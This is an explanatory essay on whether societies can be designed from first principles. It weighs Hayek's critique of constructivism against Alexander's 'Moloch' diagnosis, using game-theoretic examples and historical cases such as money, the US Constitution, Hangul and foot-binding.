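# Can a Society Be Designed from First Principles If Its Institutions Never Were?

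## The argument and the four things "incoherent" could mean

Institutional design is the attempt to choose a society's rules deliberately, such as those for making laws, owning property, settling disputes or picking rulers. People who want a better society have often hoped to do this from first principles, by starting with what human beings need and working out which arrangements would supply it. Critics in political philosophy and economics have long argued that this hope is confused. They say nobody designed the institutions people live under now, so anyone who sets out to design a whole society has misunderstood what a society is.

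The same fact can also encourage the hope. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), an essay on why societies get stuck with outcomes their members dislike, the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote that almost anyone can design a utopia, and that our society is not one because it "wasn't designed by humans". His examples are modest. In one, the government stops giving large subsidies to corporations. In another, every country halves its military and spends the savings on infrastructure. In a third, all hospitals keep compatible medical records, so that doctors stop repeating $5,000 worth of tests. Alexander argued that such changes are easy to think of and hardly anyone opposes them, but they don't happen because incentives shape institutions, much as terrain shapes a river's course. People can change those incentives, as they can level ground or dig canals, but only when they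 have an incentive to do so.

Alexander uses the lack of a designer to explain why things are worse than they could be. The economist and philosopher Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992) had drawn nearly the opposite lesson, taking it as a reason to doubt that anyone could do the whole job better. *The Constitution of Liberty* (Hayek, 1960) takes up the claim that because human beings made their civilization, they can change its institutions as they please. Hayek wrote that this would follow only if they had made it deliberately and with full understanding, or if they at least clearly knew what kept it going, and he thought neither was true. He still held that people "must always strive to improve" their institutions, but that they can never aim to remake them as a whole.

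Hayek used the term "constructivism" for the belief he was attacking, that institutions are, or should be, products of deliberate design. In *The Errors of Constructivism* (1978) he reduced it to an "innocent sounding formula", that people created their institutions and so must be able to alter them at will. The Intercollegiate Studies Institute's *Hayek on the Role of Reason in Human Affairs* includes a blunter version from Voltaire, that people who want good laws should burn the ones they have and make new ones.

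The formula and the usual reply to it both reason from how institutions began to what people can do with them now. Hayek's own wording is more careful, because his second condition has nothing to do with origins. Someone can know what keeps a thing running without having built it, as a mechanic does with an engine.

### Institutions, design and equilibrium

*Social Institutions* (Miller 2025) describes the term "institution" as "somewhat unclear" in both ordinary language and philosophy, and notes that sociologists apply it to governments, families, languages, universities, hospitals, corporations and legal systems. The dispute over design requires a narrower definition, so here an institution is a lasting set of rules, written or not, that people in a society expect one another to follow. Examples include money, marriage, courts and elections. A particular hospital is an organization, while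 the rules by which hospitals admit and bill patients are an institution. Boyd and Richerson use a similar definition in *Gene–culture coevolution and the evolution of social institutions*, where institutions are the laws, informal rules and conventions that give social interactions a durable structure.

A designed institution is one whose main rules identifiable people chose in advance for a stated purpose. An emergent institution arose from many people's actions without anyone planning the result. Language is the usual example. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson gave the classic description of such institutions as "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Norman Barry, in *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, places them between the weather, which people don't cause, and a legal code, which a legislature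 deliberately produces.

Real cases often mix design with undirected change. Boyd and Richerson write that institutions are "typically not designed consciously", but that deliberate decisions partly drive their evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* treats the difference as one of degree and says that even a dictatorship is partly a product of processes that nobody directs.

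First principles are basic aims and facts from which someone derives a design without taking existing arrangements as given. In *Discourse on Method* (1637), Descartes described an early model of this method, which he adopted for his own opinions. He would accept nothing he did not clearly know to be true, begin with the simplest objects, and move step by step to the complex ones. He also thought that buildings planned by a single architect were generally more elegant than those several people had patched up from old walls, and that towns that had grown from villages were badly laid out compared with planned ones.

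The last term is equilibrium, a state in which no one gains by changing behaviour alone, even if all would gain by changing together. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that the researchers Flood and Dresher tried out a game of this form in early 1950 by having two colleagues play it a hundred times, and that Albert Tucker then invented the story about prison sentences to make the game accessible to an audience of psychologists. The game needs only two players who each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice, and a set of payoffs such as these, from the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The first number in each cell is A's score and the second is B's.

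| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection pays A more in both cases, and since the table is symmetrical, it pays B more too. So both defect and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is an equilibrium because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0, but mutual cooperation is not, because a player who switches alone rises from 3 to 5.

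A rule can change this. If a referee fines every defector 3 points, defecting against a cooperator brings 2 points, which is worse than the 3 for cooperating, and defecting against a defector brings −2, which is worse than the 0 for cooperating. Both players therefore cooperate, and the referee never has to collect. With these payoffs, any fine above 2 points will work. The fine is a small designed institution. An emergent one could have a similar effect if people played repeatedly and fell into the habit of shunning known defectors, without anyone having proposed it.

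Hayek (1964) described this problem in *Kinds of Order in Society*. He wrote that a society has to make people obey certain rules, because each person would gain by ignoring them but the order forms only if people generally keep them. Theorists also disagree about what institutions are. According to *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, one tradition treats them as rules that guide behaviour and another treats them as equilibria of strategic games. The two descriptions fit together in the example game. "Cooperate" is a rule that each player has reason to break until the fine makes following it the better choice, and from then on each can expect the other to follow it.

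An equilibrium need not be bad, either. Where everyone drives on the left, no driver gains by being the only one to switch to the right, and the convention works well.

### The sceptic's argument

With these terms in hand, the case against designing a society from first principles can take the form of three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody designed existing institutions.
2. An institution that arose without design either holds knowledge that no designer has, or stays in place through incentives that no designer controls.
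3. People inside the system must carry out any design.
4. So the wish to design a society from first principles is incoherent.

Neither Hayek nor Alexander states the argument in this form. The second premise joins their diagnoses with an "or", but the two are very different. Hayek thought of habits, tools and institutions as adaptations to past experience. People dropped what worked badly and kept what worked better, often without knowing why it worked. On that view, an old rule may serve a purpose that no living person could describe. In Alexander's riverbed, the rule may do no good at all, and everyone may know it, but each person's incentives keep it in place.

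The two halves of the argument also have opposite implications for a particular institution. If the institution embodies hidden knowledge, replacing it is dangerous. If only incentives keep it in place, replacing it would be an improvement, but one that nobody can bring about. A critic can believe that there are institutions of both kinds, but must then explain which are which.

The third premise is an old one. Adam Smith, whom Hayek quoted with approval, mocked the "man of system" who expects to arrange the members of a society like pieces on a chessboard and forgets that every piece has "a principle of motion of its own". Alexander similarly argues that governments can change other people's incentives, but the people who work in them are competing for jobs, votes and status like everybody else.

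John Gray, a political philosopher who has written on Hayek, sets out a shorter, related argument. If no directing intelligence produced social order in any important respect, and if the human mind is itself a product of cultural evolution, then social order cannot come from "anything resembling conscious control or rational design". The argument moves from what has not happened to what cannot happen. The claim about the mind is meant to support this step, on the grounds that the mind that was supposed to do the designing did not exist, fully formed, before the institutions that shaped it.

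Nearly all the difficulty in the four-step version comes from its last word, "incoherent." Even if the three premises are true, a reader may not know what is supposed to be wrong with the wish. The word could refer to at least four complaints, some more serious than others.

### Four charges

**The aim contradicts itself.** In the strict sense, an incoherent aim is one whose parts exclude each other, like drawing a square circle. Hayek explicitly makes this charge in *The Fatal Conceit* (1988). Trial and error produces results that nobody foresaw, many of which look unjust. People who dislike those results want to seize control of the evolutionary process and shape it to their present wishes, which Hayek calls "a contradiction in terms." Fixing the outcome beforehand ends the trial and error, so nobody can control the process this way and still get its discoveries.

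A related version concerns the designer's own mind. In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek argued that the mind "can never foresee its own advance", since people's aims and ideas change along with the civilization they live in. Whoever settles the final form of society today does so with ideas that later experience would have revised. If this is a contradiction, better data and better rulers can't resolve it. But a critic who makes this charge against designers in general has to show that they want both open-ended growth and a guaranteed result.

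**The aim needs knowledge that nobody can have.** This charge is about feasibility, since wanting such knowledge involves no contradiction. Someone who knew what every person in a country needs and can do could perhaps design the country well. Hayek held that nobody can know this, because the relevant facts are scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. He thought the task of economics was to show people "how little they really know about what they imagine they can design". In the milder version of the charge, the facts exist but nobody can collect them. In the stronger version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers as the most charitable reading of Hayek, some of the facts do not exist until people act.

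**The aim depends on motives that its own diagnosis rules out.** In the prisoner's dilemma, the diagnosis was that players take whatever scores them more points, and the cure was a referee who fines defectors 3. But if the referee also likes points, and will overlook a defection in return for 1, a player who defects against a cooperator and bribes the referee keeps 4. That beats the 3 for cooperating, and the referee gains 1 as well. The cure works only if the referee lacks the motive that created the problem. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule named this mistake the inside/outside fallacy in *Inside or Outside the System?* (2013). The inconsistency is real, but it is between two of the reformer's beliefs, and the reformer could remove it by revising one of them. For instance, the reformer could design a post in which the referee earns more by honesty, or find evidence that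 referees behave differently from players.

**The aim is pointless, because no one is in a position to act on it.** Both players can see from the table that 3 each is better than 1 each, but neither can choose that outcome, because A picks only a row and B picks only a column. Good motives do not fix this. If A alone becomes public-spirited while B goes on defecting, A gets 0 and B gets 5, and they still don't reach the outcome that both would prefer to mutual defection. Alexander calls the missing position the god's-eye view, the standpoint of someone who could change everyone's behaviour at once. Moloch, the essay's title figure, is his name for the process by which competition and incentives keep producing outcomes that nobody wants when no one occupies that position.

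Answering one of these charges usually leaves the others unanswered. Proving that a planning office could gather every relevant fact would not show that it had good motives, and an honest, well-informed adviser may still have nobody to advise. The charges also differ in how long they last, since a contradiction is permanent, whereas ignorance, bad incentives and the lack of anyone in a position to act might all be worse in one country or century than in another.

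### A standard or a blueprint

The phrase "from first principles" is also ambiguous, because first principles can serve as a standard for judging institutions or as a blueprint for building them.

In the game, the judgement that 3 points each is better than 1 each uses first principles as a standard. It requires only the payoffs and the view that more points are better for the players. A blueprint also requires the size of the fine, a way to detect defection, a referee, and a reason for the referee to do the job. Alexander's little utopias are persuasive as standards. Most people would agree, for example, that a world with compatible medical records is better than one without them. But the utopias are nearly empty as blueprints, because they describe where to end up and leave out who moves first. Alexander's complaint is that agreement on the standard has not produced the change.

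Descartes kept the two uses apart. He was judging by a standard when he said that planned towns were better than ones that had grown. Yet in the same part of the *Discourse* he remarks that people do not pull down all the houses of a town merely to make the streets handsomer, and that it would be "preposterous" for a private individual to reform a state by changing it throughout. He adds that large public bodies are hard to rebuild once they have fallen, and that custom has quietly corrected many faults better than foresight could have. This is surprisingly close to Hayek's own view, given that Hayek treated Descartes as the main source of rationalist design.

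Hayek needed a standard too. He conceded in *The Constitution of Liberty* that some inherited practices survive long after they have become "more an obstacle than a help", and nobody can say that about a practice without some idea of what it should help with. He did reject one standard, justice, for judging outcomes that no one chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates his position with the example of a child born with a cleft palate. According to the entry, Hayek would grant that the condition is bad and that treating it is good, but no one has wronged the child, so treatment relieves suffering without correcting an injustice. John Rawls, the leading twentieth-century theorist of social justice, agreed that such facts of nature are neither just nor unjust, but added that the way institutions deal with them can be either. Both men judge an undesigned society by a standard,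 but they disagree about which standard fits.

The complaints about motives and about the lack of anyone to act concern carrying out a plan, so they apply to blueprints. A person can judge that a rule does harm without having the power to change it or any faith in those who do. The complaint about knowledge also applies to judging rules, because that requires knowing something about what they do, which is often hard to find out if Hayek is right about old rules. Still, it takes less knowledge to see that a rule is doing harm than to specify everything that would have to replace it.

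## Were existing institutions really never designed?

The sceptic's first premise, that nobody designed existing institutions, is a historical claim. Adam Ferguson made it in strong terms in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society*, in the same passage as his formula about human action and human design. He wrote that the multitude takes every step "with equal blindness to the future", even in enlightened ages, and that whoever first claimed a field and promised it to his heirs did not notice that he was laying the foundation of civil law. He also stated flatly that "No constitution is formed by concert, no government is copied from a plan."

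Ferguson observed that most people enjoy making schemes, but that anyone who schemes on behalf of others runs into everyone who is scheming for himself. An institution can therefore reflect many people's intentions without carrying out anyone's plan. For the same reason, Ferguson distrusted stories about great founders, such as Romulus at Rome and Lycurgus at Sparta. He accepted that the institutions credited to them had existed, but thought it more likely that these men had led people who already favoured such arrangements, and that later generations mistook old practices for inventions.

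In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek argued that the ancient Greek division between things that exist by nature and things that exist by convention had confused people for two thousand years, because "artificial" can mean either that human action produced a thing or that human design did. *Knowledge and Meliorism in the Evolutionary Theory of F. A. Hayek* (Sabooglu and Langlois, 1995) gives the example of a path that walkers have worn across a field, which is artificial only in the first sense. Hayek put such things in a separate class between the natural and the designed. He found an early hint of this class in Luis Molina, a sixteenth-century Spanish Jesuit, who called a market price "natural" because it depended on circumstances, including buyers' whims, rather than on laws or decrees.

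The classification shows that institutions can be emergent, but not which ones are. In *Kinds of Order in Society*, Hayek wrote that people had once wrongly credited language, morals, law, writing and money to an inventor or to an agreement among wise men. Historical evidence can bear on each of these examples.

### From barter to money

The best worked-out explanation concerns money. In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), the Austrian economist Carl Menger asked why people hand over useful goods for small metal disks that seem to have no use. Plato, Aristotle and the Roman jurists had answered that a law or a general agreement made the disks acceptable. Menger objected that such an important event would have happened in many places and been remembered, yet no reliable record described one.

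Menger's own explanation starts with the difficulty of barter. Suppose a potter wants shoes, a shoemaker wants corn and a farmer wants pots. No two of them can make a swap that suits both. But goods differ in what he called saleableness, meaning how easily an owner can sell them at any time for close to the going price. Someone who has to sell corn quickly in an organized market may lose a few pence on the whole amount, while someone who has to sell astronomical instruments or Sanskrit writings will do far worse. So the potter can trade his pots for the farmer's corn, which he doesn't need, and then trade the corn for shoes. All three get what they wanted, and corn has served as a medium of exchange.

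The potter gains from this even if nobody else has thought of corn as money, so the process can begin with a few shrewd traders. Others see them prosper and copy them. As more people accept the good in order to pass it on, it becomes easier to sell, which gives the next person a stronger reason to accept it. Eventually it differs from other goods in kind rather than degree, and people distinguish money from wares. Menger thought precious metals became money in the more advanced economies because nearly everyone wanted them and because they are durable, divisible and cheap to carry relative to their value. Governments later issued coins in convenient denominations, guaranteed their weight and purity, and passed laws about which money settles a debt.

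Each step needs only a person looking for a better trade, so Menger did show that money could arise without anyone intending it. His evidence that it arose this way is thinner. His argument from missing records is weak because money may be older than writing. The anthropologist Caroline Humphrey wrote in 1985 that nobody had ever described a pure barter economy, let alone watched money emerge from one. Mesopotamian temples and palaces also kept accounts in silver and barley well over a thousand years before anyone struck coins, so officials may have been involved much earlier than Menger supposed. He accepted that legislation could create a medium of exchange, and denied only that this was the sole or main way it had happened.

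### Language and the common law

Language is the sceptic's strongest example of an institution that nobody designed. Calabresi (2016), in *Friedrich A. Hayek, the U.S. Constitution, and Institutional Design*, points out that no person or committee devised French, yet there are right and wrong ways to speak it. Deliberate planning came late and mostly affected minor features. The Académie française, founded in 1635, has issued dictionaries and rulings on usage, but it inherited almost everything it rules on, and speakers still change the language without its approval. L. L. Zamenhof did invent a language, Esperanto, which he published in 1887. He borrowed most of its vocabulary from European languages, and it still has speakers, though no country has adopted it as its main language.

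The common law, the body of English law that judges built up by deciding cases, was partly designed. In the twelfth century Henry II deliberately organized its courts and procedures, sending royal judges around the country and making standard writs available, which were written orders that started particular kinds of lawsuit. The judges drew on existing customs, and later judges extended earlier decisions to new disputes until they had a large body of doctrine that no one had planned. Parliament has since replaced many of those rules with statutes.

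Some countries instead have legal codes, which look designed from beginning to end. Calabresi names the French Code Napoléon and the German Civil Code of 1900. An essay in the online magazine Cato Unbound quotes Hayek's reply to such examples, which is that no system of law "has ever been designed as a whole", and that the drafters of codes could only put existing law in order, fill gaps and remove inconsistencies. He has a good point about codes, but it is narrower than the sceptic's premise. The essay also argues that if every plan contains lessons from earlier experience, those lessons can't be what separates emergent institutions from designed ones.

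### Institutions with known authors

Ferguson's suspicion of founders is relevant to Cleisthenes, who reorganized Attica, the territory of Athens, around 508 BC. Athenians had belonged to four tribes based on descent. For political purposes, Cleisthenes replaced these with ten new tribes, each combining a district around the city, one on the coast and one inland. Each tribe supplied fifty members of a council of five hundred. Someone clearly planned this in advance, but the smallest units were mostly existing villages and neighbourhoods, and Cleisthenes left the old clans and priesthoods in place. Later Athenians added other features of their democracy, such as pay for jurors. Membership of a village unit passed from father to son, so after a few generations many citizens belonged to places where they no longer lived.

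Cleisthenes' purpose is less certain than his scheme. Herodotus thought he was imitating his grandfather, a tyrant of another city, out of contempt for the Ionian Greeks. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a fourth-century work from Aristotle's school, gives the more familiar explanation that he wanted to mix the population.

The American case is more awkward for Ferguson, since his remark about constitutions and concert appeared twenty years before a convention in Philadelphia wrote the US Constitution. Alexander Hamilton recognized that this was new. In the first of the *Federalist* papers, which urged Americans to ratify the Constitution, he wrote that Americans would decide whether societies could establish good government by "reflection and choice" or would always depend on "accident and force".

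The delegates started with institutions they knew, including two-house legislatures and common-law courts, and they kept the states. But they made definite choices about the new national government, and Calabresi argues that its electoral system still works "more or less exactly as the Framers designed". Each state has two senators, who serve six-year terms, and a third of the Senate is elected every two years. The whole House of Representatives is elected every two years, and the president every four. In his view, the framers meant to consult the people in three elections over a six-year cycle to separate lasting opinions from passing ones.

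He overstates this. Under the original text, state legislatures chose the senators, until a 1913 amendment gave that choice to voters. The legislatures could also decide how to appoint the electors who chose the president. So the 1787 plan guaranteed the people a direct vote only for the House. The timetable has changed much less than the way people fill the offices.

Calabresi was replying to an article that called legal design impossible, on the grounds that later circumstances always go beyond what the drafters imagined. Part of his answer concerns how precisely they wrote. A president must still be at least thirty-five, because a number leaves little to interpret. The commerce clause, which lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, and the ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" are much more open to interpretation. Judges have worked out their meaning case by case, and Calabresi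 describes the results as small undesigned orders within a planned one.

The metric system came closer to a fresh start. In 1791 the French revolutionary government adopted a metre equal to one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and two astronomers then spent years surveying the line from Dunkirk to Barcelona to determine its length. The planners still inherited decimal arithmetic, and the surveyors had to measure in old French units. Shopkeepers and customers were slow to adopt the new units. Napoleon's government allowed modified versions of the traditional units in 1812, and France made the metric ones compulsory again only in 1840. The revolutionaries had also divided the day into ten hours of a hundred minutes each, but this never caught on, and they suspended its compulsory use in the 1795 law that set out the metric units.

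Hayek listed writing among the undesigned institutions, and he was probably right about most scripts, but the Korean alphabet is an exception. King Sejong created it in the 1440s and explained in a 1446 publication that Chinese characters did not suit the Korean language and that many ordinary people could not express themselves in writing. The basic consonants are shaped like the tongue, lips or throat as they make each sound. Sejong inherited the spoken language and Chinese scholarship about speech sounds, and his letters form square blocks that fit beside Chinese characters. Some of his own scholars objected to the project. The government kept using Chinese for most official documents until the 1890s, and Koreans now use twenty-four of the original twenty-eight letters.

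If the first premise covers every institution, these cases refute it. Identifiable people chose the main rules in advance, and apart from the doubt about Cleisthenes, there is good evidence of what they wanted the rules to do.

### Bargains, experiments and trials

Calling an institution emergent can also hide much deliberate effort. Such effort is central to the political scientist Jack Knight's theory in *Institutions and Social Conflict* (1993), which explains institutions as by-products of conflicts over who gets what between parties with unequal power. In his chapter *The Spontaneous Emergence of Social Institutions*, Knight reasons that if rules affect how people share the benefits of social life, people will try to get the rules that give them the largest share. He says other theorists often acknowledge such conflicts but concentrate on how self-interested actions might together benefit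 everyone.

A made-up case shows how this could work. Two herders, A and B, share a well and need a rule about who waters first. Going first is worth 4 and going second is worth 2. If they can't agree, A can use another well, worth 3 to him, while B has no alternative and gets 0. A will therefore refuse to go second, since 2 is less than 3, but B will accept it, since 2 is more than 0. If herders strike the same bargain at enough wells, it will become the custom for those with an alternative to go first. Nobody planned the custom for the whole district, so it counts as emergent. But A knew which rule he wanted and why, so he was not blind to the future in the way Ferguson described.

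The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow challenged the premise more directly in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They argued that early peoples consciously experimented with political arrangements and sometimes switched between them with the seasons. In one of their examples, societies on the North American Plains gave some members the power to punish others during the buffalo hunt and took it away afterwards. Hayek had noticed something similar in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, where he wrote that the same group may live by custom in its daily routine but act under a chief's direction when it hunts, migrates or fights.

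The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argued that the evidence was often too thin to support their claims about early cities without rulers, and the historian Walter Scheidel thought they gave too little weight to material conditions such as farming and population. It is also hard to settle this question from prehistory, because excavators can find out that a town changed its houses or burials, but seldom whether anyone discussed the change first. This is a problem for sceptics too, because a lack of evidence for design in prehistory does not show that there was none.

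The economist Vernon Smith (2016), in *Design Is the Source of Variation; Selection Is the Filter*, combines design with undirected change. Inventors and entrepreneurs design new products and processes, and other people decide which ones survive by choosing what to pay for. Henry Ford designed the Model T, and buyers preferred it to many steam, electric and other petrol cars. The carriage trade shrank and better roads followed, a pattern of change that Smith says no one could have anticipated.

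The metric system fits this description fairly well, since the metre survived its trial and the ten-hour day did not. But Smith's examples come from markets, and he insists that selection depends on voluntary choices and the freedom to fail. Citizens can't turn down a constitution the way customers can turn down a car, and a country usually tries only one at a time. For laws, then, selection may be weak or may mostly reflect the preferences of people in power, which would bring us back to Knight's explanation.

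### Designed parts of an undesigned whole

Hayek himself thought society contained a great deal of design. He distinguished an organization, in which someone assigns people positions and tasks for a purpose, from a spontaneous order, in which people adjust to one another under general rules that serve no common purpose. Families, farms, firms and governments are all organizations, but they belong to a larger spontaneous order that includes the market. Calabresi gives the example of a car company whose managers direct the work inside it, including the assembly line. The company buys some parts from other firms when that is cheaper than making them, and no one directs this network of companies.

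Calabresi complains that Hayek's writing implies two pure types of order. This is unfair, since Hayek had written in 1964 that every society of any complexity must use both. But he denied that people could combine them however they liked. In his view, legislators can improve the general rules of a spontaneous order, but direct commands to particular participants will disrupt it.

This leaves the question of where the general rules come from, which Barry (1982), in *Hayek's Theory of Spontaneous Order II*, identifies as a problem for the theory. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek argues that such rules first arose without design and that people gradually learned to improve them, but he concedes that a spontaneous order could rest on rules that are "entirely the result of deliberate design". The order would still be spontaneous because what happened under the rules would depend on circumstances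 that their designers could not know. Evgeny Morozov gives a modern example in The Ideas Letter's *The Race That Never Ends*. Companies such as Uber and Airbnb engineer the conditions for a market and then leave buyers and sellers to trade within them.

A weaker version of the premise still holds. People have designed many parts of their societies, but nobody has designed a whole one, and even those who broke with the past on one matter relied on inherited arrangements for nearly everything else. Sejong left the Korean language and the monarchy as he found them, and the Philadelphia delegates left most private law to the states.

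This version doesn't favour any particular politics. Diamond (1980) notes in *F. A. Hayek on Constructivism and Ethics* that Hegel and Marx also believed institutions had evolved without conscious design, although Hayek classed both as constructivists. Thinkers who share this premise have drawn very different conclusions about how much of society people should try to control.

Even if no one designed existing institutions, it doesn't follow that no one could design a society. Ferguson may have been right in 1767 that nobody had ever formed a constitution by common agreement, but the Americans later did so. Hayek's own comparison with crystals makes a similar point. Nobody can build a crystal atom by atom, but a chemist can create the conditions in which one will form, while controlling only its general character. A sceptic who thinks nobody could ever design a whole society therefore needs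 a reason beyond the historical record. Hayek offered one, that a completely organized society could use only as much knowledge as a single mind can digest. That claim about minds and information would need its own defence even if every institution in history had grown up by accident.

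## Does surviving without a designer make an institution good?

Critics of design often treat an institution's age as evidence that it holds knowledge no designer has. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the British politician Edmund Burke wrote that he was afraid to let people live on their own "private stock of reason", which he suspected was small. He thought they would do better to draw on "the general bank and capital of nations and of ages". Burke accepted that institutions sometimes had to change, because a state could not preserve itself without some means of change.

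Burke didn't explain how tradition came to contain anything valuable. Hayek did, and *Critical rationalism and institutional change in Hayek* divides his explanation into variety, transmission and selection. Some people break an existing rule and act differently without necessarily understanding why the new behavior is better. Others copy them or learn from them. Groups whose rules help their members coordinate then prosper and grow, while other groups weaken or disappear. Hayek rejected Social Darwinism and insisted that this process selects among rules and customs rather than people with different genes.

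As a case for leaving an old institution alone, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Over many generations, people tried many different rules.
2. Rules that worked badly died out, because people dropped them or because the groups that followed them declined.
3. The surviving rules therefore suit the problems people face, often for reasons that nobody can state.
4. So a rule's long survival is a reason to keep it, even if nobody knows what it is for.

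The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a good example of this in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root, and its bitter varieties release cyanide when eaten. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the fibre and starch for two more days before baking them. Henrich says the work takes about a quarter of a woman's day.

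Suppose one of these women tried to save time by just boiling the roots. Boiling removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate symptoms such as vomiting, so the shortcut would seem to work. But small doses of cyanide can cause goitre, nerve damage and paralysis over years, and by then she would have little reason to suspect her cooking. Henrich pointed out that the Portuguese took manioc to West Africa in the early seventeenth century without the Amazonian methods. Chronic cyanide poisoning was still a health problem in parts of Africa hundreds of years later.

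So a practice can contain knowledge that none of the people following it could explain. But chemists eventually explained it and can measure how much cyanide remains after each step. Manioc processing also has features that many institutions lack. Large numbers of households have prepared the root, its chemistry stays much the same, and a careless cook harms her own family. A law about slavery or inheritance may harm mostly people who have no say in whether it continues.

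### Fences, standing and fallen

The English writer G. K. Chesterton gave reformers related advice in *The Thing* (1929). He imagined a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer, Chesterton wrote, would tell this person to go away and think, and might let them remove the fence only once they could explain its use.

People often cite Chesterton's fence alongside Hayek, but the two arguments are different. Chesterton reasoned that somebody built the fence and presumably thought it would do some good, so a reformer can try to find out what the builder wanted. If a custom emerged over generations, there may be no such intention to find. A Tukanoan cook who followed Chesterton's advice would keep every step, and she would be right. But people following the same advice would also have to keep a useless custom forever if nobody could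 work out how it began. The advice makes more sense as a demand for a serious search. If that search finds no use for the fence, that should count as some reason to remove it.

Jason Crawford (2025), in *Chesterton's Missing Fence*, applied the advice to people who want to restore old customs. He argued that before putting a fence back up, someone should learn why it came down and what problems it caused. They might then decide to rebuild it, or to plant a hedgerow or put up a sign instead. A commenter, dr_s, gave the example of people who long for more community but forget how closely tight-knit communities policed their members' sexual behaviour.

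Traditionalists who count a custom's long survival in its favour should also count dying out against it. Another commenter, Aaron D. Franklin, objected that the two cases aren't symmetrical, because building a wall normally needs a good reason whether or not one stood there before. A third, Viliam, noted that leaving a community is much easier than joining or creating one, so people may end up with fewer communities than they want. Customs can therefore disappear for reasons that have little to do with their value, and they can survive for such reasons too.

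### A worse convention that lasts

Suppose a village of twenty people trades by an old convention, and a better one becomes available. Anyone who keeps the old convention gets 3, whatever their trading partner does. Two people who both use the new one get 4 each, but someone who tries it with a partner who hasn't switched gets 0.

| | B uses the new convention | B keeps the old one |
|---|---|---|
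| **A uses the new convention** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A keeps the old one** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If a share *p* of the village has switched, the new convention yields 4*p* on average and the old one yields 3. Switching is worthwhile only if 4*p* is greater than 3, so more than three quarters of the village must already have switched. The village is in equilibrium when everyone uses the old convention and also when everyone uses the new one, although all twenty people would prefer the new one.

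People's mistakes and experiments don't necessarily lead a population to the better convention. The economist Peyton Young, in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), and Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993), modeled people who usually choose what works best for them given what others have been doing, but occasionally choose something else. They proved that in games like this one, if such deviations are rare enough, a population spends nearly all its time using the convention that is harder to dislodge, even if the other would make people better off.

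Suppose that each year everyone in the village picks the convention that would have done better against last year's mix of choices, but each person has a one-in-ten chance of doing the opposite. The village would escape the old convention only if at least sixteen of its twenty people deviated in the same year, which would happen about once in three trillion years. It would slip back from the new convention if at least six deviated, which would happen about once in ninety years. So if the village reached the better convention, it would probably lose it within a century. An observer who found the old convention in use a thousand years later would be wrong to take its age as a sign that it was good.

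Foot-binding in China may have lasted for a similar reason. Families broke and bound their daughters' feet for roughly a thousand years. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996) that parents who disliked the custom were unwilling to stop alone because they expected a daughter with natural feet to have trouble marrying. In the late nineteenth century, reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. This gave the daughters of members a pool of possible husbands. Mackie reported that in one rural area south of Beijing, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to zero by 1919.

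Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates gave a different explanation in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017). They argued that foot-binding kept young girls sitting still at spinning and other handwork, and that it declined as factory-made goods replaced what the girls produced. If they are right, the custom had a use that outside observers had missed. But it supported household income by crippling the children who did the work, so that use is hardly a reason to have kept it.

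### Competition between groups

Hayek's theory offers one reply to the village example, since he thought groups with better rules would outcompete the others. The villagers might see that people in the next village are better off under the new convention, and copy them. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), Boyd and Richerson used a mathematical model to show that a better convention can spread fairly quickly this way. At least one group must adopt it first, and its neighbours must be able to see the benefit.

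The process is much slower if bad rules disappear only when the groups that follow them break up. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (1995), Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of how often groups in New Guinea had died out to estimate that a single beneficial trait would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way. A rule that started spreading in the Middle Ages might still be spreading now, long after the conditions that made it useful have gone.

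In *Spontaneous Market Order and Social Rules* (1986), the economist Viktor Vanberg identified a deeper problem with Hayek's account of how rules spread. Hayek sometimes explained their spread by their benefits to the individuals who adopted them, and sometimes by their benefits to the whole group. These can conflict, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. A village of cooperators does better than a village of defectors, so competition between villages favours cooperation. But a lone defector in the cooperative village does better still. If people copy their most successful neighbours, defection will spread, and the village may lose its advantage before it outgrows its rival. Vanberg concluded that a rule's benefit to a group doesn't by itself explain why members follow it.

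Menger's account of money avoids this difficulty because each trader gains by accepting a good that is easy to sell. An institution that emerges this way doesn't need competition between groups. Rules against profitable cheating need something extra, such as punishment, and Vanberg's criticism applies to those rules.

The economist James Buchanan agreed with Hayek about the value of markets but thought Hayek's suspicion of deliberate reform led him to accept the evolutionary alternative uncritically. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan wrote that evolution may produce "social dilemma as readily as social paradise". He judged institutions by whether the people living under them could agree to them, a test that an old institution might fail.

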